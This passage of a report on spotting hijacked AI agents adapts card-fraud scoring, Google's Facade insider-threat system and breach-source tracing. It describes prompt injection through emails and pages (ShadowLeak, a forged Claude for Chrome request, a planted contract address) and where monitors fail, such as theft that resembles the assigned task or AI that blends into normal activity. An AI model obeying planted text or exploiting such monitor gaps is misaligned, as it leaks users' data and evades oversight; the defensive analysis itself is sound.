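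The three signs are not independent, though. Newsletters are full of links with long tracking codes, and a user who asks an agent to open one of these links produces a new destination, a long address and a short delay together. Multiplying the percentages for innocent sessions suggests that 0.09% of them would show all three signs. If newsletters raise the true share to 0.2%, the combined ratio falls to 216 and the chance of a hijack to about 1 in 460. A random forest can learn that the signs often occur together, but when a newsletter reader and a hijacking victim have identical features, it can't tell them apart without data on what the user asked for.

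In a service with 10 million sessions and 100 hijacks a day, an alert on every session with all three signs would catch 43 of the hijacks but also flag about 20,000 innocent sessions. Fraud teams avoid having too many alerts by ranking payments by score and investigating only the top of the list, up to their alert budget, the number of alerts their investigators can examine in a day.

A high threshold can greatly raise precision. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) examined scores for 2.4 million cards over 15 days, using data from the payments company Worldline. Overall, 0.13% of the cards were fraudulent, compared with 23% of those with scores above 0.95 and 62% of those with scores above 0.99.

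### False alarms in bank data

Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) measured the value of a card's history in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, using data from the Spanish bank BBVA. They drew a sample from about 900 million payments, generated 236 features for each payment in it and trained a random forest. They tested the model on 1.852 million payments not used in training. To compare it fairly with the bank's existing system, they set the threshold for a recall of at least 89%. They later chose a second threshold that accounted for each payment's size.

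| | Existing system | New model, first threshold | New model, second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 289,124 | 53,592 | 133,254 |
| Missed frauds | 4,741 | 5,247 | 4,729 |
| Precision | 11.7% | 41% | About 22% |
| Estimated cost | €444,560 | €678,283 | €255,066 |

At the first threshold, the new model was far more precise than the bank's existing system but cost more, because the frauds it missed were larger, averaging €122 against €26 for those the existing system missed. Wedge and colleagues then multiplied each score by the payment amount before applying a threshold. This gave up almost two-thirds of the gain in precision but saved roughly €190,000 compared with the existing system. A model without the history, which used only each payment's own details, was much less precise, at 18.7% at the first threshold.

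The savings depend on the low cost assumed for each false alarm. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of all wrongly blocked purchases never go through and that the bank loses a 1.75% fee on those. That comes to about €1 per false alarm, excluding investigators' time. An agent provider that pays someone to read each flagged session would have a much higher cost per false alarm. It also has no payment amount to multiply by, so it would need a measure of data sensitivity that ranks a password above a public report.

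The 41% precision also depends on a test set limited to cards that had been used fraudulently at some point, where about 2.3% of payments were fraudulent. Across all of the bank's payments, the share was about 0.014% according to the paper's counts, although its text gives a figure below 0.002%. If the new model's false-positive rate of 2.96% also held for the bank's other cards, its precision would be 0.4%. The false-positive rate may well be lower on cards with no history of fraud, but the test did not include any.

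Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, used a more realistic test. They replayed 21.8 million European card payments from 2013 and 2014 day by day, allowed investigators only 100 alerts a day and delayed most labels by a week. On average, 70% of the alerts from their best method were real frauds, compared with 66% on a second dataset from later in 2014. But the first dataset had about 304 frauds a day, so the 70 correct alerts caught less than a quarter of them.

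The same group's 2017 paper, which covers more than 75 million payments, also reports results by card. About three-quarters of the alerted payments were fraudulent, but only 35 to 37% of the cards that investigators checked had been used for fraud, because several correct alerts often concerned the same stolen card. An agent provider could similarly overestimate how many hijacked sessions it catches if it counted every malicious call in a session as a separate success.

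### Card fraud is more common than hijacking

The newest official European figures do not transfer directly to agents, because they measure fraud by value. Fraudsters took about 0.002% of the value of all payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, or €4.2 billion, according to EBA (2025), an announcement by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. That percentage includes bank transfers, some of them very large. Cards accounted for €1.3 billion of the fraud, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025). They made up 81% of fraudulent transactions in the euro area in the first half of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026).

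A count of fraudulent payments is closer to a count of hijacked sessions. Wickramanayake and colleagues found that the share of fraud in real research datasets ranged from 0.004% to 1.84%. Fraud accounted for about 2,000 per million payments (0.2%) in the data Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used, and about 136 per million at BBVA. The estimates of hijacking from the open web range from 0.3 to 13 per million sessions. Hijacks would therefore be at least ten times rarer than fraud at BBVA, and possibly thousands of times rarer than fraud in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data.

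This difference would greatly reduce the precision of even a good fraud system. In the 2015 test, a day's 100 alerts contained about 70 of 304 frauds and 30 of 160,000 genuine payments, a recall of 23% and a false-positive rate of 0.019%. At those rates, a provider with 100 hijacks in 10 million sessions would catch 23 of them and raise about 1,900 false alarms, a precision of 1.2%. The same reasoning applied to Carcillo and colleagues' top score band, where 62% of cards were fraudulent, also gives a precision of about 1.2%. At the lowest estimate of three hijacks a day, the provider would catch fewer than one.

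Both calculations assume that hijacked sessions stand out from ordinary ones as clearly as fraudulent payments stand out from ordinary payments. No published test on live agent traffic appears to settle this. Hijacks might stand out more, since a mail assistant has less reason to contact strangers than a shopper has to try a new shop.

### Late and selective labels

A fraud model needs labels, and most arrive late. In the system Nguyen and colleagues measured, the company had blocked 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. Some cardholders report a fraud weeks later. If nobody disputes a payment for long enough, the company assumes it was genuine and labels it that way when training the model.

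The company thus has a small set of recent labels from investigators and a much larger, older set from disputes and the absence of disputes. Training one model on both sets works badly because the old labels outnumber the new. In the 2015 test, such a model reached an alert precision of 56%. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained a separate model on each set and averaged the two models' scores, precision rose to 70%.

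The investigators' labels are also biased because investigators examined only the payments that the model selected. A model trained on these labels learns mostly about the kinds of fraud it already scores as risky. A standard correction gives more weight to payments that were unlikely to be selected. In the 2017 study, this correction lowered precision, probably because it reduced the influence of the riskiest payments, which were the most useful for training.

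Investigators could also check some payments at random. Carcillo and colleagues simulated this by reserving 5 of each day's 100 checks for random choices, and the alerts became less precise. They had more success when they added 1,000 random, unchecked payments a day to the training data and assumed that all were genuine, which raised precision by 5.84%. This assumption would be even safer for agents. If 1 session in 100,000 is hijacked, a provider that added 1,000 sessions a day would mislabel a hijack about once every 100 days. Innocent examples are therefore easy to collect, but hijacked ones are scarce. A provider can't easily do without hijacked examples either, since Carcillo and colleagues tested six methods that look for unusual payments without fraud labels, and all performed very poorly.

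Random checks help estimate the current error rate of automatic decisions, which alerts can't do. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that no amount of past data alone can guarantee that rate. The proof compares two worlds with identical records up to today, one where every recently approved payment will turn out to be genuine and one where they will all turn out to be fraudulent. A bank can't tell which world it is in until it learns which payments were fraudulent, so any guarantee needs an assumption about how fast fraud can change. Deng proposes checking a known, random share of payments, including those the model would approve, and adding a safety margin that grows as the results age.

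This remedy requires a lot of human review. Deng's simulations on three financial-crime datasets made the favourable assumption that fraud did not change. The model could decide between 67% and 84% of cases by itself, but people still had to review between 24% and 46% of all cases, including audits. For 10 million sessions a day, that would mean at least 2.4 million reviews. A provider could instead review a far smaller random sample, but it would need about 300,000 sessions to have a good chance of including one hijack. The sample could therefore only set an upper limit on prevalence and would supply almost no examples to learn from.

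### Patterns that change

Lucas and Jurgovsky distinguish three ways in which a fraud model can become outdated, and all three would affect a model that scores agents' actions. Ordinary behaviour can change, for example when a provider releases a new tool and millions of sessions begin contacting new destinations. The share of bad events can change, for example during a large campaign of malicious emails. The same features can also change in meaning. An attacker who learns that large transfers trigger alerts may send the data in small pieces, so a small transfer would no longer be a sign of safety.

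In 2015, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested the effect of sudden change by joining payments from October 2013 to payments from September 2014. In the month after the join, alert precision fell from 76% to 37% for a model trained only on delayed labels, and from 79% to 59% for the method that also used investigators' recent labels. Precision rose after the join in another pair of months, so changing habits are not the only influence on it. The group later found that precision depends heavily on how many frauds there are to catch on a given day.

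A provider can detect a change in ordinary behaviour without labels. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, trained models to tell which of two days a Belgian card payment came from. If a model succeeded, people had shopped differently on those days. The 92 days studied fell into four groups: working days; Saturdays and most Fridays; Sundays and public holidays; and school holidays. Adding the type of day to the fraud detector's inputs barely helped, and made detection worse in two of five test weeks. Still, a provider could compare activity before and after a new release in the same way to learn whether its account profiles had gone out of date.

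Some features can be updated infrequently. When Wedge and colleagues recalculated card histories only once every 35 days, precision at the first threshold fell from 41% to 36%. Providers could probably recalculate an agent account's typical data volume about as rarely, but they would need to update its list of known destinations more often. Otherwise, a destination the user began working with yesterday would keep triggering alerts for a month.

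### A leak that nobody disputes

Card-fraud detection works as well as it does partly because victims report fraud that the bank's model missed. They notice it because money has left their account through a charge they don't recognize. In ShadowLeak, the user received a normal report and the data remained in the mailbox, so the user had no reason to alert the provider.

Payment fraud has begun to resemble agent hijacking, in that an outsider decides what genuine credentials are used for. The EBA reports a rise in the manipulation of payers, and FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* explains that fraudsters may persuade legitimate users to authenticate a fraudulent payment. But the deceived payer still loses money and is likely to find out.

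Without disputes, a provider can badly overestimate its detector's recall. Suppose that 100 sessions are hijacked, the detector finds 30, and customers report two of the others. The provider knows of only 32 hijacks, so it might calculate recall as 30/32, or 94%, when it is really 30%. The detector could miss an entire type of attack without lowering this estimate, as long as the victims never noticed.

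If the provider treated undisputed events as genuine, as banks do, the 68 unreported hijacks would also enter the next training set labelled as innocent sessions. Among millions of sessions, they would hardly affect what the model learns about innocent behaviour in general. But they might include nearly every example of a particular attack, and the model would then learn to classify that attack as harmless. A bank eventually corrects many such mistakes through disputes.

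### Substitutes for disputes

Red-team sessions, in which testers attack the provider's own agents, give reliable labels immediately and in any quantity. But they cover only the attacks testers think to try, so they miss methods that only real attackers have thought of, and professional testers may also neglect the crude injections common on the web. Test accounts may also have short histories and artificial mailboxes, so a model could score well just by recognising them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues guarded against a similar error by removing card numbers from the features, so that a model couldn't recognise defrauded cards instead of fraud. A provider should likewise remove account names and attackers' domains, and test the detector on types of attack absent from its training data.

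Customer reports describe real attacks, but they over-represent harm that people can see. A strange message in the sent folder is much more likely to prompt a complaint than a web request from the provider's servers. Companies with security teams will probably report more than individuals do, so a model trained on reports may learn to recognise business accounts. Reports can also be wrong. Wickramanayake and colleagues describe "friendly fraud", in which cardholders dispute purchases they made themselves. Similarly, a user might forget asking an agent to share a file and report a theft.

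After someone discovers a malicious page or domain, the provider can also search its old telemetry for sessions that had contact with it. Bargury similarly used public GitHub archives to reconstruct the attack on Cline. The search can reveal victims who never complained, but reviewers must still separate the agents that obeyed the planted text from those that only read it. This method works better for large campaigns on public pages, which researchers are more likely to find than a single email in a private mailbox. The provider must also have kept its records long enough.

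Such discoveries give the fairest estimate of recall, as long as the detector played no part in them. If a newly found page hijacked 40 sessions and the detector flagged 10 of them at the time, the detector's recall on that attack was 25%. Treating the 40 sessions as independent gives a confidence interval of about 13% to 41%. But all 40 agents obeyed the same planted text, so the result may be a poor guide to how the detector would perform against another attacker.

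## Comparing an agent with its context, as insider-threat programs compare employees

Companies that look for data theft by their own staff can't rely on victims' reports either, so they have very few confirmed cases to learn from. Their insider-threat teams therefore learn what ordinary work looks like and search for departures from it.

*Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini et al., 2018) explains that malicious insiders are commonly divided into traitors, who abuse their own access, and masqueraders, who use someone else's. According to one survey covered in the paper, profiling each user's behaviour may work well against masqueraders. A hijacked agent is closer to a masquerader, since an outsider directs actions taken under the user's name. But a human masquerader brings their own habits, such as favourite commands, whereas in a hijacked session the same model writes the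 calls for both the user and the attacker. The style of the calls will probably not change, so the provider has to look at what the agent accessed and whom it contacted.

### Why counting misses the theft of one document

The simplest way to look for data theft is to count files opened, pages printed or bytes sent. This can catch an employee who downloads a whole archive in one night. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Facade* that counting finds only flagrant thefts, and only after the fact. It misses small thefts, such as that of a single chip design or financial plan, and ShadowLeak was a theft of this kind.

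An experienced analyst would ask whether an employee would normally open a given file. The answer depends on the employee's role, team and projects, and on whether they have worked with the file's owners. A product plan, for example, is routine reading for the team that wrote it but unusual for someone in another division. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) adds the current task and the kind of data to these factors. It argues that handwritten rules and trained models both still produce far more false positives than analysts can review because so much context is needed.

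### How Facade scores an access

Google has used a system called Facade since 2018 to answer the analyst's question automatically for its workforce of more than 100,000. Facade covers documents, database tables and requests to internal websites and services. Each event is one person accessing one resource at a particular time, and the software builds separate descriptions of the person and the resource.

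The context, which describes the person, is mainly a weighted list of colleagues who attend the same meetings, review the same code, share a manager or belong to the same cost centre. It also includes the person's job family and length of employment. The action, which describes the resource, is a weighted list of the people who have accessed that resource before. Facade is a content-blind detector that ignores what a document contains, and it also ignores whether the person viewed, edited or shared the document.

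One neural network turns the context into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar things close together. Another network does the same for the action. If both lists have length one when treated as vectors, the anomaly score is their cosine distance:

score = 1 − (context embedding · action embedding)

In this invented example, each embedding has three numbers, far fewer than a real system would use. A phone engineer has the context (0.8, 0.6, 0). A phone design document has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), which gives a score of 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. A table of video creators' earnings has the embedding (0, 0.28, 0.96), which gives 1 − 0.168 = 0.83. The access rules would let the engineer open either resource, but only opening the earnings table would look strange.

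Because the context describes people through their colleagues, Facade can score a new employee, or one who has just changed teams, without retraining.

### Training without examples of theft

Google had almost no attacks to train on, so Kantchelian and colleagues made artificial ones out of ordinary logs. Suppose Alice opened a design document and Bob opened a sales table. The training data contains both real events and two invented ones, which pair Alice's context with the sales table and Bob's with the design document. Training lowers the scores of real pairs and raises those of mismatched pairs. The team used ten mismatched pairs for each real one.

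Some mismatched pairs are perfectly plausible, for instance when Alice and Bob do the same job. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that this does not matter in the ideal case, with unlimited data and a suitable training objective. The resulting model ranks events by a quantity called lift, where a is the action and c the context:

lift = P(a and c) / (P(a) × P(c)) = P(a given c) / P(a)

The lower the lift, the higher the anomaly score. A table that only three auditors ever open is rarely opened overall, but its lift for those auditors is high, so their access gets a low score. A first-contact feature like the one in the card-fraud comparison instead treats every new destination as equally anomalous, whatever the user asked for.

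A model can also separate real pairs from mismatched ones without learning anything useful. If both descriptions contained the person's username, the model could separate the pairs almost perfectly by checking whether the names matched. But the names would match for every event in the live logs, so the model would score them all zero, including thefts. Timestamps can cause the same problem. To detect such shortcuts, the team withheld half of all people and resources from training, then tested the model on later events involving those people and resources.

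### From events to people

At Google's scale, even a good scoring method ranks many innocent events near the top. Facade therefore removes a high-scoring event when other people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, because they probably shared a business reason. At the strictest thresholds, this filter cut the false-positive rate by a factor of more than 20 for requests to internal websites and services and almost 2 for tables, but it made no noticeable difference for documents. The filter relies on several people being much harder for an attacker to compromise than one. That may not hold for agents, since the same planted text could hijack several that read it.

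Facade then combines each person's actions from the past seven days. It groups similar actions into clusters and adds up the highest score from each cluster. For example, a person might have three similar web requests with scores of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66, and one document access with a score of 0.80. Their total is 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.50, whereas a plain sum would give 2.84. Loading a single page can create many log entries, so a plain sum would mostly pick out busy people. If Facade used an average, a thief could lower it by doing more ordinary work.

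### Google's attack exercise

To test Facade, fifteen Google employees, most of them software engineers, spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their own work. Their targets included plans for unreleased hardware, AI research, undisclosed security flaws and the finances of a media platform. They used their normal credentials and chose their own methods, but did not take any data out of the company. Investigators later matched the employees' reports to 980 logged events, out of about 10 billion logged a year.

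Facade had been trained on a year of logs ending 90 days before the exercise. The table shows how many of the highest-scoring events analysts would have had to review to find the attackers' events. The daily workloads are calculated from 10 billion events a year, or about 27 million a day.

| Share of events reviewed | Reviews a day | Attack events found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1 million | About 80 | 1 of 980 |
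| 1 in 100,000 | About 270 | 4 of 980, all from the search for hardware plans |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 2,700 | Almost 10% of the 307 hardware events, and at least one event in three of the four scenarios |

At the threshold in the top row, the false-positive rate is below 0.0003% and recall over single events is about 0.1%. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that such low recall is acceptable because an analyst who finds one malicious event will investigate the person and find the others, and because many of the events Facade missed were harmless in themselves, such as looking up a colleague in the staff directory. They still judged reviewing single events too expensive to use alone.

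Ranking people worked better. With ten audits a day, less than 0.01% of the workforce, Facade found three or four of the fifteen attackers, a recall of 20 to 27%. Over two weeks that would be 140 audits, or about 40 for each attacker found. Real insiders are presumably much rarer than fifteen at a time, so most audits outside an exercise would find nobody. The calculation also assumes that analysts recognise every attack they look at. Google reports that within weeks of its introduction, Facade uncovered several malicious events nobody had suspected, but it gives no exact count.

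A Facade model whose training data ended a year before the exercise performed about as well at the strictest thresholds as one trained on recent data, despite the reorganisations and new projects in between.

### Error rates in other insider-threat research

Most published detectors have far higher false-positive rates, often above 1%. *AnyThreat* (Haidar, Gaber and Kovalchuk, 2018) reports a system that detected about 87.5% of insider threats, with a false-positive rate of 3.36% at best. The system scored each employee's activity in four-hour blocks. In a company with 100,000 staff and two blocks per working day, that rate would mean about 6,700 false alerts a day. The paper lists earlier systems with false-positive rates from 0.18% to 4.73%, but notes that none were tested on data designed for insider threats.

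Haidar and colleagues used the CERT dataset, the field's standard test. Carnegie Mellon University generated it by simulating the logins, emails, file copies and web visits of an invented company's staff, then adding malicious insiders. Kantchelian and colleagues criticise it for generating innocent behaviour by random sampling, which makes the simulated staff much more predictable than real employees. Departures from such regular habits are easy to detect, so a detector would probably have a higher false-positive rate in a real company.

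One comparison supports this. Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, cites a study in which existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.99 on the CERT data and 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer dataset in which language models simulate the employees. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in a single number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

ChimeraLog is also artificial, so the 0.83 score does not predict performance in a real company either. A provider that tested a detector against scripted innocent sessions would also risk overrating it, because hijacked sessions are easier to spot when the innocent ones are unusually regular.

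### Real employees and planted insiders

ADAMS, a program run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used the real computer activity of about 5,500 people at an undisclosed organisation, each of whom produced about 1,000 records a day. An independent team invented thefts, sabotage and fraud based on documented cases, then added the corresponding records to the logs of real users. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, describes PRODIGAL, the detection system that SAIC and four universities built for the program.

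PRODIGAL could compare someone with a peer group, such as people under the same manager, or with their own past behavior. Comparing each day with the same person's other days gave the best results in the first experiments. Young, Memory and colleagues warn in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* that an insider who turns malicious gradually can make the theft part of the baseline of their own past behavior.

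The researchers usually reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious case ranks above a randomly chosen innocent one. In September 2012 the data contained 98 user-days (one person's activity on one day) with planted malicious activity. Two of the detectors ranked them as follows:

| | AUC | In the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
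| General anomaly detector | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Detector for a leader recruiting colleagues to steal together | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

The general detector had a much higher AUC, but an analyst who could review only 500 user-days would have found 3 malicious ones with it and 43 with the other detector. An AUC of 0.970 means that the typical malicious day ranks above 97% of innocent days. In a month with about 150,000 user-days, the remaining 3% is 4,500 innocent days. At the same AUC, a provider with 10 million sessions a day would have 300,000 innocent sessions ranked above a typical hijack.

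The specialised detector did well because the planted scenario, three colleagues stealing designs to start a rival company, closely resembled the one it was built for. It ignored 33 of the 98 malicious user-days because they did not fit its assumptions. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, described the same trade-off. They favoured anomaly detection for threats nobody has seen before, but said handwritten descriptions of known threats have historically worked better in cybersecurity.

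For two planted conspiracies in October 2012, Young and colleagues report that PRODIGAL's best detector ranked the first malicious user-day 17th and 13th among about 150,000. However, the team could identify the best detector only after learning which user-days were malicious, and the best detector changed from month to month. In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, Goldberg, Young and colleagues combined many detectors without using that information and came within about 5% of the best one's AUC over 16 months and 54 planted incidents.

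They could not measure the true false-alarm rate, because nobody knew whether any of the real employees were malicious. They counted every alert on a user-day without planted activity as false. A provider that added red-team attacks to live agent traffic would have to make the same assumption. Malicious activity made up about 0.08% of user-days in ADAMS, 80 times the invented hijack rate of 1 in 100,000.

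### Equal scores, unequal workloads

Flynt used language models as the detectors. The benchmark simulates 51 days at a company where three employees are careless, disgruntled or malicious. The models first read records from before any wrongdoing began. This tested how many innocent people they would flag. They then searched the later records for suspects and investigated each one in detail. The main ranking covers the disgruntled and malicious employees.

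DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both found the two culprits and accused one innocent person, which gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 67% and an F1 of 0.80. But in the innocent period, DeepSeek had flagged 1 of 48 employees (2.1%) and Llama had flagged 39 (81.3%). Their final scores were the same because the detailed investigation cleared nearly all of Llama's suspects. With Llama, that investigation would have to examine most of the company, and a provider could not investigate most of its 10 million sessions in the same detail.

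A test on 48 people is also too small to confirm a low false-positive rate. One mistake in 48 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 0.1% to about 11%, so DeepSeek's 2.1% does not show that the model would be usable at scale.

The wrongly accused employee was a victim of the malicious insider, who had phoned him and then logged in to his account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models in the test connected the call with the login, but eight still treated the employee as a suspect. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared him, because his own devices were in normal use on the same day. A provider could make the same mistake by suspending the user of a hijacked agent for data theft.

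Flynt also found that requiring two separate warning signs before investigating someone excluded the careless employee, whose only warning sign was a password or key in a code submission. A similar rule for agents could miss a leak that takes a single request.

### What could replace an agent's colleagues

Kantchelian and colleagues state that Facade does not cover AI agents, which have no meetings, code reviews or managers from which to build a context. They believe that training on mismatched pairs could be adapted, but leave open how to describe an agent. Three kinds of information are plausible candidates:

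| Possible context | Closest equivalent in Facade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | None; Facade infers a person's work from colleagues | Often vague, and the detector has to read a private prompt |
| The agent's configuration, meaning its tools and its developer's instructions | Job family | Millions of people may use one general assistant |
| Other agents doing the same task | Colleagues | The provider must first decide which tasks are the same |

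The action would be a tool call, described by the kinds of task in which agents had previously used the same tool, file type or destination. To train the model, a provider could create mismatched pairs by combining the request from one session with a call from another. It would have to watch for shortcuts here too, because the model may learn to match languages if, for example, a request in Dutch leads to a call that opens a Dutch website. Taking the request and the call in each mismatched pair from the same account would remove many such clues.

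The provider should also fix the context before the agent reads anything from outside. If the context included everything in the model's input, an attacker could plant an email explaining why the agent needed to visit a certain site. Kantchelian et al. note that a Google employee could similarly alter their context by arranging meetings with colleagues they don't normally meet, but other people would notice, whereas planting text takes the attacker little effort and alerts nobody. Fixing the context early does not help when the attacker forges the request itself, as Manifold Security did with Claude for Chrome.

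Facade's data preparation would also need to change. It discards the first access to any resource, because the resource has no history yet to describe it, and all accesses to any resource that more than 2,000 people use in a day. It would therefore discard the first access to an attacker's new domain and every access to a popular file-sharing site. These gaps matter less to Google, which is protecting resources inside the company, than to a provider, which is mainly worried about outside destinations.

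Training on unlabelled logs looks feasible. Kantchelian and colleagues copied attack events into the training data as if they were normal. With 16 copies, or about 1.6 per million training events, Facade still ranked some attack events in the top 1 in 10,000, but it did worse than chance with 256. The highest estimate from the open web was 13 hijacks per million sessions. If two in every 20 calls in a hijacked session are malicious, that is 1.3 malicious calls per million, spread over many different attacks. A large campaign could still add enough copies of one attack to make it look normal.

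If a provider matched Facade's person-level results, it would flag 0.01% of innocent sessions and catch 23% of hijacked ones. With 100 hijacks in 10 million sessions a day, it would get 23 true alerts and 1,000 false ones daily, a precision of about 2.2%. A provider might do worse than this, because Facade had two weeks and an average of 65 events to catch each attacker, while a hijacked session may contain one or two malicious calls.

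### The email summary, scored in context

The agent discussed above was supposed to summarise the day's email but opened an address the user never mentioned. In the earlier example, 15% of innocent sessions and 90% of hijacked ones contacted a destination new to the account. Alerting on every such contact would produce about 1.5 million false alerts a day and 90 true ones.

The request can be added as context. Suppose that 1 million of the 10 million sessions are email summaries, that 20 of these are hijacked, and that only 0.5% of the innocent ones contact a new destination. The lift of a new contact in this context is 0.5% / 15%, or about 1/30, so the call gets a high anomaly score. An alert limited to email summaries would catch 18 hijacks and flag about 5,000 innocent sessions. Its precision is 0.36%, sixty times higher than without context, but email summaries account for only a fifth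 of all hijacks.

Also requiring the other two signs from the earlier example, an unusually large request and a short delay after outside content, would reduce the hijacks caught from 18 to about 9. If the signs were independent among the 5,000 innocent sessions, only 30 of those sessions would remain, and precision would reach 22%. But newsletter links make the signs overlap here too, and if one in ten of the innocent sessions has both, 500 false alerts remain and precision is 1.7%. The benefit of context therefore depends on how often innocent sessions have both signs, which the provider would have to measure in its own traffic.

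For a research request, the same call is very weak evidence of hijacking. If 60% of innocent research sessions contact a new destination, the lift is 4, so the call scores as more normal than average. A new contact would be only 1.5 times as common in hijacked sessions as in innocent ones, compared with 180 times for email summaries.

### New agents, open-ended tasks and job-like theft

Facade can compare a new Google employee with peers from the first day, because the employee already has a manager and a cost centre. For a new agent, the provider has only its configuration. If the developer built the agent from a common template, the provider can use the history of similar agents. An agent that does something new, such as negotiating freight contracts, has no useful peers, and a high score may mean only that the model's training data included no work of this kind. If the provider waits for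 the agent to build up its own history, the agent is unprotected in its first weeks, and an attack during that time would become part of its baseline.

Comparing an agent with other customers' agents may mislead too. *Rising From the Ashes* notes that a detector trained on one organisation's users rarely transfers directly to another, because roles, workflows and acceptable behaviour differ. An agent at a law firm may send contracts to strangers every day, but the same tool call would be alarming from an agent in a hospital's records office. A provider has thousands of such customers, and many will be too small to supply their own baseline.

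Open-ended requests weaken the comparison even for familiar agents. A user who tells an agent to deal with whatever email arrived overnight has authorised it to read almost anything and write to almost anyone. The provider could divide the session into smaller tasks and judge each call against the current one. But the agent chooses those tasks after reading the email, so text planted there could influence both the call and the task it is judged against.

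Theft that looks like the assigned job is the hardest to detect. Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade's main limitation is that it can't detect an employee who steals files directly related to their own work, and Google relies on other defences for that. The experts in *Signals in the Noise* similarly warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal activity. A hijacked agent may blend in even if it isn't that advanced, because the user has already given it a job that involves private data and outside contacts.

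In ShadowLeak, reading the personnel email and opening an unfamiliar web page both fit the user's request. Similarly, suppose a user asks an agent to send a contract to a supplier, but an attacker has planted a different address in the supplier's latest email. The request involves sending a contract, the configuration includes a tool for sending mail, and other agents routinely send contracts to new addresses. The theft differs from the assigned task only in who provided the address, and none of the three kinds of context records that.

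## Tracing many hijacked sessions to one source

A single agent that sends a contract to a new address looks much like any other agent. But if the agents of 20 unrelated customers all send data to that address after reading the same obscure page, the page is suspicious. Banks use the same reasoning to find shops where criminals copy payment cards.

### How banks find a compromised shop

Criminals usually copy a card in one place and spend with it elsewhere, so the fraudulent payments don't reveal where the leak happened. The cardholder's earlier, genuine payments might. Common-point-of-purchase analysis searches them in five steps:

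1. Collect cards with confirmed fraud.
2. List the shops where each cardholder paid in the months before the fraud.
3. Count how many of the defrauded cards have each shop in their history.
4. Compare that share with the share of all cards that have the shop in their history.
5. Investigate shops with a large excess, and find the other cards that thieves may have copied there.

Galileo's *Common Point of Compromise*, a card processor's guide, explains that a bank can then restrict spending at the shop, warn cardholders and replace their cards before anyone misuses them.

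The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2013) reported on one such analysis after criminals stole 40 million card numbers from the US retailer Target. A small New England bank had issued just over 120,000 cards, and customers had used nearly 6,000 of them, almost 5%, at Target during the breach. The bank bought back 20 of its own cards from a website that sold stolen card data. One was no longer valid, and customers had used all the other 19 at Target between 29 November and 15 December.

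In a random sample of 19 cards, about one would have a Target purchase in its history. The chance that all 19 would have one is 0.05^19, or about 2 in 10^25. Even if the bank had checked a million equally popular shops, it would almost certainly not have found such a match by chance. The bank's choice of recently issued cards also helped, because customers had used a few of them only at Target.

Most searches start without a suspect, and simple rankings then mislead. A ranking by number of defrauded cards puts the busiest shops at the top, and a ranking by share of defrauded cards favours tiny shops where two of three customers happened to be victims. Araujo, Almeida and colleagues (2020), in *BreachRadar*, start from the share of defrauded cards and correct it in two ways. They assume that thieves copied each card only once, so that a card's fraud counts mainly against the likeliest place,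 and they demand more evidence before suspecting a place that few cards have used. Their software gives each defrauded card one unit of blame and divides it equally among the places where the customer paid. It then estimates the probability that each place leaked:

probability = (blame on the place + 0.2) / (cards used there + 15.2)

The constants act like 15.2 imaginary cards, almost all free of fraud, and stop tiny shops from ranking high by chance. If a shop is assigned all the blame for 3 of its 6 cards, its probability is only 15%, but a shop assigned all the blame for 200 of its 600 cards gets 33%. The software then divides each card's blame again, in proportion to these probabilities. If a card was used at three shops with probabilities of 30%, 8% and 2%, they are assigned 75%, 20% and 5% of its blame. The software alternates between the two calculations until the numbers barely change.

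Araujo and colleagues tested this by adding artificial leaks to real payment data. When thieves misused 10% of the cards that had passed through a leaking place, precision and recall both exceeded 90%. When the researchers doubled the number of defrauded cards by marking others at random, recall was about 75% at 50% precision.

### From shops to pages, messages and tools

For an agent provider, a hijacked session is like the defrauded card, and everything the agent read before its first suspicious action is like the shops. That includes web pages, emails, software packages and the tools themselves, since attackers can plant instructions in either data or tools (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

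The provider should have less history to search than a bank does, because an agent usually acts on planted text within the same session, whereas a card may have months of purchases behind it. However, *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) lists places where text can persist between sessions, such as an agent's long-term memory, a shared file or a database row. In those cases, the provider would have to trace the text back to the earlier session that wrote it there.

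Suppose reviewers confirm 12 hijacks among a day's 10 million sessions, and that agents read 50 million different items that day. If an item has nothing to do with the hijacks, the chance that k or more of the n hijacked sessions contain it is:

P = sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

Here p is the share of ordinary sessions that contain the item, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i sessions out of n. Four invented items give these results:

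| Item | Hijacked sessions | Ordinary sessions | Ratio | Chance of coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine's home page | 10 of 12 | 70% | 1.2 | 25% |
| Popular news page | 3 of 12 | 1% | 25 | 1 in 5,000 |
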